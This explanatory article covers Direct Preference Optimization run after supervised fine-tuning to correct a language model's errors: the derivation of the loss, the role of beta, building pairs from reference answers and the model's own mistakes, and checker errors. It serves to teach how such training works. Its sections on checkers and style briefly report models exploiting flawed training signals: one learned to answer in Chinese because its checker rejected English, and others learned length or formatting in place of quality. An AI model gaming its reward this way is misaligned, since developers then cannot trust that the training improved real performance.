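# Direct Preference Optimization as a correction step after supervised fine-tuning, and the role of beta

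## What are supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and why run one after the other?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are two ways to train a language model further after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In SFT, developers take prompts with given answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. In DPO, they take a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt and adjust the model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most successful way to fit a model to people's judgements.

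Some developers use DPO as a correction step. They fine-tune a model on answers known to be right, collect the prompts it still gets wrong, and run DPO with the right answer as the chosen one and the model's own wrong answer as the rejected one.

The terms *reference answer* and *reference model* are easy to confuse. A reference answer is the answer known to be right, also called the gold answer or the ground truth. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model, normally the copy that SFT produced, and DPO measures every change against it. The reference model's own answers can be wrong, and the prompts collected for correction are ones it answered incorrectly.

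### Log-probability and the SFT loss

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

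$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $y_t$ its token at position $t$. A product of several hundred numbers below 1 is inconveniently tiny, so practitioners take logarithms, and the product turns into a sum. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability about −1.02. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer to zero, the more probable the answer. Long answers tend to have much lower ones than short answers, simply because the sum has more terms.

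SFT maximises this quantity over a dataset of prompts and answers. As a loss to minimise, the objective in *Select and Improve* (2026) reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters. This is the ordinary token-level cross-entropy loss: at each position, training raises the probability of the one token that the given answer has there.

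Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model only on right answers. Suppose that, asked for the capital of Australia, a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. SFT on "Canberra" raises the 0.3. Since probabilities sum to 1, the total for all other answers must fall. The probability of "Sydney" will probably fall too, but only as a side effect, because the dataset doesn't record that the model ever gave that answer. *Q&A 3*, from Nathan Lambert's course on post-training (the training that follows pretraining), describes SFT as the "all-positive" special case of a wider family of losses and says that learning from one's own mistakes is something SFT "structurally cannot do". That slightly overstates the limitation, because a developer can find the prompts a model fails and add more right answers for them, although the loss still doesn't include the wrong answers.

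### From preferences to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues describe classic RLHF as having three phases. First, developers run SFT. Second, they sample pairs of answers from the resulting model, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a separate *reward model* that scores answers in line with those choices. Third, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. DPO has the same objective but uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The derivation below explains how this is possible, and Lambert's *Lecture 6* gives a longer version with every line written out.

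It begins with a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge picking answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, a property the whole derivation relies on, so they stay the same if both rewards rise by ten points.

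Next comes the objective that RLHF maximises:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the trained model $\pi$ produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. The prompt stays the same throughout, so with $\pi(y)$ as shorthand for $\pi(y\mid x)$ it is a sum over all possible answers:

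$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

We can estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

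This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they merge into one. Flip the sign, divide by $\beta$, and the task is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

That is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator, summed over all answers, does not come to 1, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs this. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the model in training, so bringing it in shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best $\pi$ where it was. And a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide. Hence

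$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and the probabilities then rescaled to sum to 1.

For example, suppose the reference model gives the right answer to a prompt probability 0.2, a common mistake 0.5, and all other answers 0.3. The right answer has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The right answer's weight is multiplied by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, which gives 1.48. The weights sum to $Z$ = 1.48 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.28. Dividing by $Z$ gives optimal probabilities of 0.65 for the right answer, 0.22 for the common mistake, and 0.13 for the rest.

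For a real language model nobody can carry out this sum, since $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer. DPO avoids it by using the formula backwards. Take logarithms, solve for the reward, and the result is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward function therefore corresponds to an optimal model, and we can recover the reward from that model, up to a term $\beta\log Z(x)$ that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This is why the 2023 paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. In the toy case, the log-ratio of new to old probability is 1.18 for the right answer and −0.82 for the common mistake, a difference of 2. Multiplying that by $\beta = 0.5$ gives the reward difference of 1 without computing $Z$.

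All that remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the optimal one, and to maximise the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the observed choices. With $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected answer, define the *margin*

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}$$

and the DPO loss for one pair is

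$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$$

averaged over all pairs in the dataset.

Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reproduces code from the original implementation that computes the same quantity in a more readable order. The code takes the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers under the current model, then subtracts that gap under the reference model. Each pair therefore requires four log-probabilities. The two from the reference model never change, so one can compute them once before training, which halves peak memory use, according to Lambert.

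At the first step, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a margin of 2 lowers the loss to 0.31. A margin of −2, which means training has made the rejected response more likely relative to the preferred one, raises it to 1.31.

A positive margin doesn't mean the model now prefers the right answer, because the margin measures only the change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a log probability 5 lower than the wrong one, and training narrows the gap to 2. The margin is 3, but the model still gives the wrong answer about seven times the probability of the right one, and a user would see little improvement. This matters more for correcting errors than for adjusting tone, because an error is fixed only when the model actually produces the right answer.

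Using DPO for correction also does not quite fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the worse answer some chance of winning because human judges disagree. In a correction dataset, the reference answer always wins by construction, but the model assigns a probability of 1 only when the difference in reward is infinite. The loss on these pairs therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, with no minimum at any finite margin. In practice, the length of the run and the size of the steps limit this growth, so the optimum in the derivation indicates the direction of training more than where it will stop.

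### Why SFT comes first

DPO needs a reference model, and the choice of model matters to the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues recommend two ways to get one, both of which involve running SFT before DPO. In their pipeline, the answers in each pair are sampled from the reference model, so they advise using the SFT model as the reference whenever it is available. It may not be available to someone who downloads a public preference dataset. In that case, they recommend first running SFT on the chosen answers, which fits a model to them by maximum likelihood, and using the result as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the distribution that the answers came from.

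The closed-form solution gives another reason to run SFT first. It multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that starts with almost no probability still has almost none afterward. With the rewards and $\beta$ of the toy case, no answer can gain more than a factor of 7.4, so a right answer that starts at one in a million ends at seven in a million at best. DPO on a finite set of pairs does not obey this ceiling exactly, because minimizing the loss keeps pushing the margin past any given value. Still, it is fair to describe DPO as shifting probability among answers that the model might plausibly give. SFT's objective has no such built-in dependence on the starting point. It raises the probability of the given answer however low it starts, and so makes good answers likely enough for a comparison with the model's mistakes to be useful.

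OpenAI, which has offered both methods to customers as a service, recommends the same order. Its guide *Direct preference optimization* recommends running SFT on a subset of the preferred responses, with attention to their quality and how well they represent the task, and then running DPO on the fine-tuned model. OpenAI says that a model trained on the desired responses first "can better identify correct patterns", but gives no measurements to support this. It also doesn't present DPO chiefly as a tool for fixing errors. The guide asks for a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, which suits correction, but the uses it lists are generating summaries that focus on the right things and chat messages with the right tone and style.

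Measurements do exist elsewhere. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, compared several orders of training on a model with 7 billion parameters. The last stage in their recipe is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model generates answers and a checker, often a simple program, scores them. On a set of ten benchmarks the averages were:

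| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. DPO also didn't improve every score. The score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9 after DPO and recovered only with reinforcement learning.

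In a companion experiment, Ettinger and colleagues tested whether more SFT would have done as well. They took a development version of the model that averaged 70.3 and continued SFT on the chosen answers from their preference data. The average fell to 64.5, with losses on every benchmark. DPO on the full pairs, which included those same chosen answers, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. They conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than what the model had already seen in SFT, and so no longer worth imitating, but that the contrast with a much worse answer was still informative. This is good evidence that DPO can add something after SFT has stopped helping. It is less direct evidence for correction, because the chosen answers came from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, rather than from reference answers, and the rejected ones came from a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, rather than from the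 trained model's own mistakes.

### Where the sequence stands in 2026

Olmo 3 follows a pattern that became standard in open recipes in 2024. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to the Allen Institute's Tülu 3, released in November 2024. Meta's Llama 3 had used SFT and DPO a few months earlier, in six rounds without online reinforcement learning. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the process. In the conversation that accompanies the survey, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that DPO "starts to disappear" from the leading recipes at about this point, and that developers moved preferences into the reward used for reinforcement learning instead. For several of the strongest open models of 2026, including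 DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers trained a group of specialist models and then trained a single general model to match them.

So DPO is no longer the standard second step at the frontier, but some developers still use it, often later in training. The Swiss project Apertus, which like Olmo publishes its whole recipe, released version 1.5 in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports running SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, with a short final stage for the smaller model to align it with the project's published charter. Most of the DPO was online, meaning that at each step the current model wrote several answers to a prompt, another model judged them, and the best and worst became the pair. For the larger model, online DPO alone led to short and brittle answers, so the team first ran ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. The DPO stage raised the average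 on the project's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports the same order for its reasoning models, with online DPO at the end.

The DPO stage in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) is closer in scale to a correction step. The recipe starts with SFT on 4.4 million examples, continues with five stages of reinforcement learning on about 169,000 prompts, and ends with DPO on only about 1,000 pairs. The pairs are on-policy, meaning that their answers are sampled from the model being trained. Developers of specialised models sometimes skip reinforcement learning. *Keepace.ai* (2026) describes a sports and health model trained with SFT and then DPO, with an extra SFT term on the chosen answer to keep the model close to what it learned during SFT.

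OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used self-serve fine-tuning lost the ability to start on May 7, 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models stop working when their base models shut down, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models listed in the DPO guide, shut down on January 14. The recommended order still applies, but newcomers now have to follow it elsewhere, most obviously on a model with downloadable weights.

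## How are reference answers paired with the model's own wrong answers?

A correction dataset starts with prompts that have known answers. Before training, developers set some of these prompts aside for testing and keep them out of both SFT and DPO. Related prompts should stay on the same side of the split, since a model can do well on a test prompt just because it has seen a near-copy. In *DiaWhisper-DPO*, Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model to transcribe clinical interviews and label each speaker as doctor or patient. They split their Chinese recordings by patient, so that nobody in the test set also appeared in training.

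### Building a pair

After SFT, the model answers each remaining prompt several times. The answers have to be sampled randomly, because a model that always picks the most probable token writes the same answer every time. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew six answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.9.

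The next step is to mark the model's answers. For a multiple-choice question, comparing two strings is enough. For a maths problem, a checker can extract the final answer and test whether it equals the reference answer, and for a program it can run a set of tests. Free text usually needs a person or a judge model, which is a language model prompted to assess answers. Some failures can be recognised without a reference answer. Li and colleagues looked for stretches of training audio where their model had repeated a token eight times in a row, a sign that it was stuck in a loop, and sampled about 500 of these for each training run. This test is easy to run, but it finds only loops, so it would miss a fluent transcript that attributed the doctor's words to the patient.

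Suppose a prompt asks what two adults and three children pay if an adult ticket costs £12 and children travel at half price. The model answers eight times, giving £42 five times, £60 twice and £30 once. One possible pair is:

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | An adult ticket costs £12 and a child's ticket is half price. What do two adults and three children pay? |
| Chosen (reference answer) | Two adults pay 2 × £12 = £24. Three children pay 3 × £6 = £18. The total is £42. |
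| Rejected (model's answer) | Two adults pay 2 × £12 = £24. Three children pay 3 × £12 = £36. The total is £60. |

The two answers differ only in the forgotten discount and its consequences, so the model can learn little else from them during DPO. The developer could also have used the £30 answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes sampling 16 answers to each question and rejecting the most frequent wrong one, which here would be £60. This focuses training on the model's most common mistake.

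Common errors can crowd out rare ones, so developers may want to cap the number of pairs for each type of error. The evidence that balance matters is modest. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of mathematical errors. The model scored 59.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when trained on a random mixture, and between 58.6% and 59.0% when one type of error dominated.

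After training, the model has to write answers to the held-out prompts, because the training statistics can look excellent even when its answers haven't changed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests, using pairs the model itself had generated. By the end of training, the model ranked almost every pair correctly relative to the reference model, but its freely generated answers were the same as before, even on four prompts from the training set.

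### Where the method comes from

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced an early relative of this procedure, Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They had the SFT model answer prompts from an SFT dataset, then trained it to prefer the dataset's answers to its own. With their loss function, each round is almost the same as DPO. The newly trained model then writes new rejected answers and serves as the reference model for the next round. Over several rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16.

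SPIN does not grade answers, and treats the dataset's answer as better purely because of its source. In one published pair, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The chosen answer starts with a disclaimer about not having current data, then gives buses as the answer. The rejected answer says 55% travel by car, 23% by public transport, 12% by bike and 10% on foot. After one round of training, the model gave a hedged description without percentages. Chen and colleagues think the model may have hallucinated the figures, and if so, this is an improvement. But most English cities outside London have more people driving to work than using any other form of transport, so the rejected answer may well be right about cars and the chosen one wrong about buses.

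SPIN's training stops changing the model only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. SPIN therefore trains the model to imitate the dataset, and the dataset's quality limits the result. Chen and colleagues describe the chosen answers as human, but the ones in their experiments came from dialogues that other researchers had generated with OpenAI's models.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM as Policy*, added the marking step and called the result "mistake-oriented DPO". They were building a moderation model for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The model looks at a video's frames, text and user comments, writes out its reasoning, and either assigns the video to a category of violation or passes it. After several passes of SFT through the data, they sampled several answers from the model for each video in the same dataset, and paired answers that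 matched the reference verdict with answers that did not. They also had pairs from the preparation of the SFT data. A larger model had drafted the reasoning and reviewers had corrected some of the drafts, so each corrected draft could be paired with its faulty original.

After deploying the moderator, Lu and colleagues looked for videos where its verdict conflicted with users' reports, dislikes or comments. Human reviewers decided the correct label. If the moderator had been wrong, the larger model wrote a new answer, which became the chosen answer, and the moderator's original answer became the rejected one. A few hundred cases were enough for a daily update. On a test set of 1,000 videos, accuracy was 87.4% without DPO and 92.4% with it. Lu and colleagues did not compare this with the same amount of further SFT, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from DPO itself.

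What counts as a mistake depends on the task. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) trained models to play students with particular misconceptions, for use in training teachers and AI tutors. One such student always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so it gets 182 − 125 = 63. If a teacher explains borrowing, the simulated student should correct itself. If the teacher says only that 63 is wrong, it should stand by its answer or ask why. Most models instead give the correct answer, 57, straight away, so the rejected answers in this dataset often contain the right arithmetic.

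Do and colleagues used the SFT model's own failures as the rejected answers. For the chosen answers, they had GPT-4o-mini write three responses to each piece of feedback, then used it as a judge to discard unsuitable ones. They paired each failure with every remaining response. This gives up to three pairs per failure and shows the model several acceptable wordings, although GPT-4o-mini wrote all of them. Reinforcement learning gave them more consistent improvements than DPO on these pairs.

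### Choosing the right answer

The chosen answer can be the written reference or a correct answer from the model itself. Yu and colleagues, who were training a model to judge other models' answers, took both answers in each pair from their SFT model. Such answers use the same vocabulary and format and are about the same length, so correctness accounts for more of the difference between them. The model can also already produce both answers.

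The drawback is that the model has to succeed at least once. If each sample is right with probability $p$, then $k$ samples include at least one right and one wrong answer with probability

$$1-p^{k}-(1-p)^{k}$$

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p=0.5$, six samples have a 97% chance of including both a right and a wrong answer. With $p=0.05$ the chance is only 26%, so most prompts this hard yield no pair. A written reference answer lets the developer use nearly all of them, because one wrong sample is enough. More sampling would also recover some of these prompts, but when Xu and colleagues took more samples, they obtained pairs for more problems and the trained model did worse. They suspect that the model almost always got the additional problems right or almost always got them wrong, and that training on these was useless or harmful.

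A model's own answer can also reach the right result by faulty reasoning, and a checker that tests only the final line will accept it. This matters because a bad chosen answer probably does more damage than a good rejected one. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that lowering the probability of one good answer does little harm because a model usually has many others, while raising the probability of a poor answer takes probability away from all the good ones. Their argument is weaker for questions with a single short answer, where there may be no good alternative.

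Written reference answers can be poor too, even when they are correct. For example, a model trained to prefer a bare "£42" may stop showing its working. At the start of every epoch, Morimura and colleagues have the current model answer each prompt, and they drop the pair if a reward model scores this answer above the chosen one. In correction, this filter would remove reference answers that the model can already improve on, as long as the reward model can recognise a mistake.

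### Real failures and planted errors

The rejected answer can also be made by adding an error to a correct solution. Xu and colleagues found that small errors such as miscalculations, wrong substitutions and missing terms made up about 75% of the errors of the 7-billion-parameter model they studied, and they added errors of this kind. They first have the model solve each problem five times and pair one correct solution with one incorrect one, as usual. They then tell the same model to introduce an error into a step of the correct solution by replacing, swapping or deleting something, which changes about ten tokens. They keep the edit only if the changed step is still close to the original in edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other.

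Planting an error in the correct answer gives precise control over what the two answers have in common. In the ticket example, one could change £6 to £12 and leave the rest unchanged. Xu and colleagues had the model itself make the edits because they expected it to be better at finding where it tends to make mistakes. They also added an SFT term on the correct answer, since near-identical pairs can lower that answer's probability.

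Training on planted errors alone raised the model's MATH score from 52.2% to 58.1%, about as much as training on real failures alone (58.2%), and training on both raised it slightly more, to 59.9%. But in speech transcription, Li and colleagues got better and steadier results from real failures than from artificial ones. A likely reason is that planted errors help only if the model is prone to them. If the model already gives an error almost no probability, lowering that probability further changes little that a user would notice.

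That risk is greater when another model invents the errors. Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, prompted GPT-4o as an "error inducer" to write marginally wrong outputs for 130,000 clinical examples. This avoids sampling and marking the trained model's answers, but the errors come from GPT-4o instead. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes cruder DPO data, in which the rejected answer is a random wrong label for classification tasks and an empty string for maths and trivia questions. A model can learn to prefer any answer to an empty string without learning which answer is right.

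### Where to look for errors

Developers can collect errors on the prompts they used for SFT or on fresh ones. Lu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both reused the SFT prompts, which is convenient because those already have reference answers. But a model that has seen a prompt and its answer several times may reproduce the answer. It then makes few errors, and those errors don't represent well the ones it will make on new prompts. A disproportionate number are also likely to come from prompts whose reference answer is wrong or ambiguous, because such answers are hard to learn from the rest of the data.

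Yu and colleagues used different prompts for SFT and DPO. They had GPT-4o compare each pair of candidate answers in both orders. If it picked the better answer both times, its judgement went into the SFT data. They saved the other prompts for DPO, so the model had not trained on them when it generated answers for pairing, and they were hard enough for it to make mistakes. A developer with too little data to hold any back can train two temporary models on half the prompts each and collect each one's errors on the other half. This requires extra training and produces some errors that the final model would not have made.

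### When pairs teach length or style

When every chosen answer is a reference and every rejected answer is the model's own, any consistent difference between the two sources also separates chosen answers from rejected ones. For example, if the references are long and formatted with headings, DPO can lower its loss by making the model write long answers with headings.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how informative such a habit is. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen answers that have some feature, such as bold text, and $p_r$ the share of rejected answers that have it. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when both answers or neither have it, can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

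$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

If 90% of reference answers and 20% of the model's answers use bold text, guessing which answer is the reference from bold text alone is 85% accurate. Collecting more pairs from the same two writers doesn't reduce this accuracy. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. One writer may use more bold text than the other in maths and less in coding, so the differences cancel out in the average, but the model can still exploit each of them.

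Curci and colleagues tested this on pairs where a larger model always wrote the chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family always wrote the rejected one. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. In a comparison dataset, where a judge had ranked answers from many models, it was longer in 55% of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters. DPO on the comparison dataset raised one small model's average score by 4.8 points, while DPO on data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Yet during training, the models distinguished chosen from rejected answers much more accurately on the fixed-pair data, which suggests they were learning something easier than quality.

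Length could not be the whole explanation, because two of the fixed pairs gave poor results despite having almost no difference in length. For one of these, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the formatting features of answers to school maths problems. It scored 83%, where guessing would score 50%, and it scored 100% for another pair of models.

This evidence applies only indirectly to correction. Curci and colleagues studied answers from larger and smaller models rather than references and mistakes, and they didn't test whether changing the style of the answers improved the results. The Olmo 3 pairs also came from one larger and one smaller model, and DPO on them still raised the average score, so a difference in style doesn't always ruin a dataset. But a correction dataset with written references also pairs answers from two different writers, so it should get the same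 checks.

Those checks take little work. The developer can count how often the chosen answer is longer and by how much, then train a formatting-only classifier like the one Curci and colleagues used, separately for each kind of task. All pairs from one prompt should go into the same data split, because otherwise the classifier's score may partly reflect features of the prompt. If the classifier does much better than chance, the developer can use the model's own correct answers, rewrite the references in the model's format, or draw the chosen answers from several writers. Drawing answers from nine models instead of two improved the average for three of the four models that Curci and colleagues trained, though the gains were smaller than with judge-ranked data. The developer should also remove answers that hit the token limit, as they did, since otherwise the rejected answers may be identifiable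 just because they are cut off.

Balancing the data beforehand is safer than correcting for length during training. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that, on pairs ranked by human annotators, ordinary DPO made an 8-billion-parameter model's answers 68 tokens longer and a 0.5-billion-parameter model's 96 tokens longer. An existing length correction removed most of the increase but left the models biased toward the shorter answer.

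### When the rejected answer is right

A rejected answer may also be correct but written differently from the reference. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes a checker that marked "62°" wrong because the reference answer was "62". *TinyV* (2025) lists similar cases, including a correct interval that differed from the reference only by having ∞ instead of +∞.

Correct answers that the checker wrongly rejects can be rare among all answers and still common among the rejected ones. Suppose the model answers 90% of prompts correctly, and the checker catches every wrong answer but also rejects 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejects 100 that are wrong and 45 that are right, so 31% of the rejected answers are correct. If the model's accuracy improves to 97%, that share rises to 62%. A developer therefore has to check the rejected answers more carefully as the SFT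 model improves.

Answers marked wrong are sometimes correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic marking. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. In another study, 16.4% of the answers collected as a model's wrong answers were right, because the reference was incomplete or the checker didn't match equivalent answers. In one knowledge dataset discussed later, most of the rejected answers were correct.

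If the checker's errors follow a pattern, the model can learn it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an extreme case from reinforcement learning, in which a checker rejected every answer written in English and one model learned to answer in Chinese. DPO on pairs from such a checker would create the same incentive. Similarly, a checker that rejects answers containing degree signs would teach the model to leave them out.

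A judge model can recheck the rejected answers, but it is not reliable enough to mark answers alone. On 500 maths problems covered by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If a developer keeps a failure only when both reject it, and their errors are independent, just 1.7% of correct answers are wrongly kept as failures. The errors probably overlap, so the true figure would be higher. This method also discards about a third of the real failures, which is usually acceptable because each lost failure means only one fewer pair.

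Neither check helps if the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark. When the reference is wrong, DPO may make a wrong answer more likely and a right one less likely. One warning sign is that most of the model's samples agree with each other and disagree with the reference. Rejecting the most frequent wrong answer selects exactly these cases, so a person should read some of them before training.

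## What does a DPO update do that more supervised training does not?

A developer with a set of mistakes and their reference answers could run more SFT on the reference answers. DPO also needs a rejected answer for every prompt and more computation per example, so it is worth using only if it has an advantage over more SFT. The two methods differ in their gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that records, for every parameter in the model, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

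### The two gradients

For one prompt and its reference answer, the SFT gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c)$$

Stepping against it raises the log-probability of the reference answer. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r)\big]$$

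The first term in the brackets is the SFT update on the chosen answer. The second is the same kind of update on the rejected answer with its sign reversed, so it lowers that answer's probability. The bracketed expression is multiplied by $\beta$ and by a weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ between 0 and 1. The reference model appears only inside this weight, so it changes the size of a pair's update but not its direction.

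At the first step, the margin is zero and the weight is 1/2. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that the weight falls continuously as the margin grows. It is 0.12 when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 2, and below 0.01 at 5. If updates for other pairs have pushed $\beta\Delta$ down to −2, the weight is 0.88. DPO therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that have made the least progress. Rafailov and colleagues tried leaving the weight out and found that the language model could degenerate. Without the weight, training just increases the difference between two log-probabilities, which it can do indefinitely by making the rejected answer less probable.

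SFT has no such weight, but its gradient still shrinks as the probability of the reference answer nears 1. *Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the difference when it describes SFT as applying uniform pressure, even to an answer that already has a probability of 0.99. DPO slows instead when the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has shifted far from its starting value in favor of the preferred answer, even if the model still prefers the mistake.

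### A table of three answers

The effect of each gradient is easiest to see in a model that is just a table. Suppose a prompt has a fixed list of possible answers, and each answer $y$ has its own adjustable score $z_y$. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO in this setting. The log-probability of an answer rises at a rate of $1-\pi(y)$ with its own score and falls at a rate of $\pi(k)$ with the score of any other answer $k$. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) applies the same rule to single tokens. Putting it into the two gradients, with $\eta$ for the step size and $w$ for the DPO weight, gives the change that one step makes to each score:

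| Answer | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | $+\eta\,(1-\pi(y_c))$ | $+\eta\beta w$ |
| Rejected | $-\eta\,\pi(y_r)$ | $-\eta\beta w$ |
| Any other answer $k$ | $-\eta\,\pi(k)$ | 0 |

SFT lowers the score of every answer other than the one it trains on, in proportion to that answer's probability. DPO is more targeted because it moves only the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen and rejected terms both contain $-\pi(k)$, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

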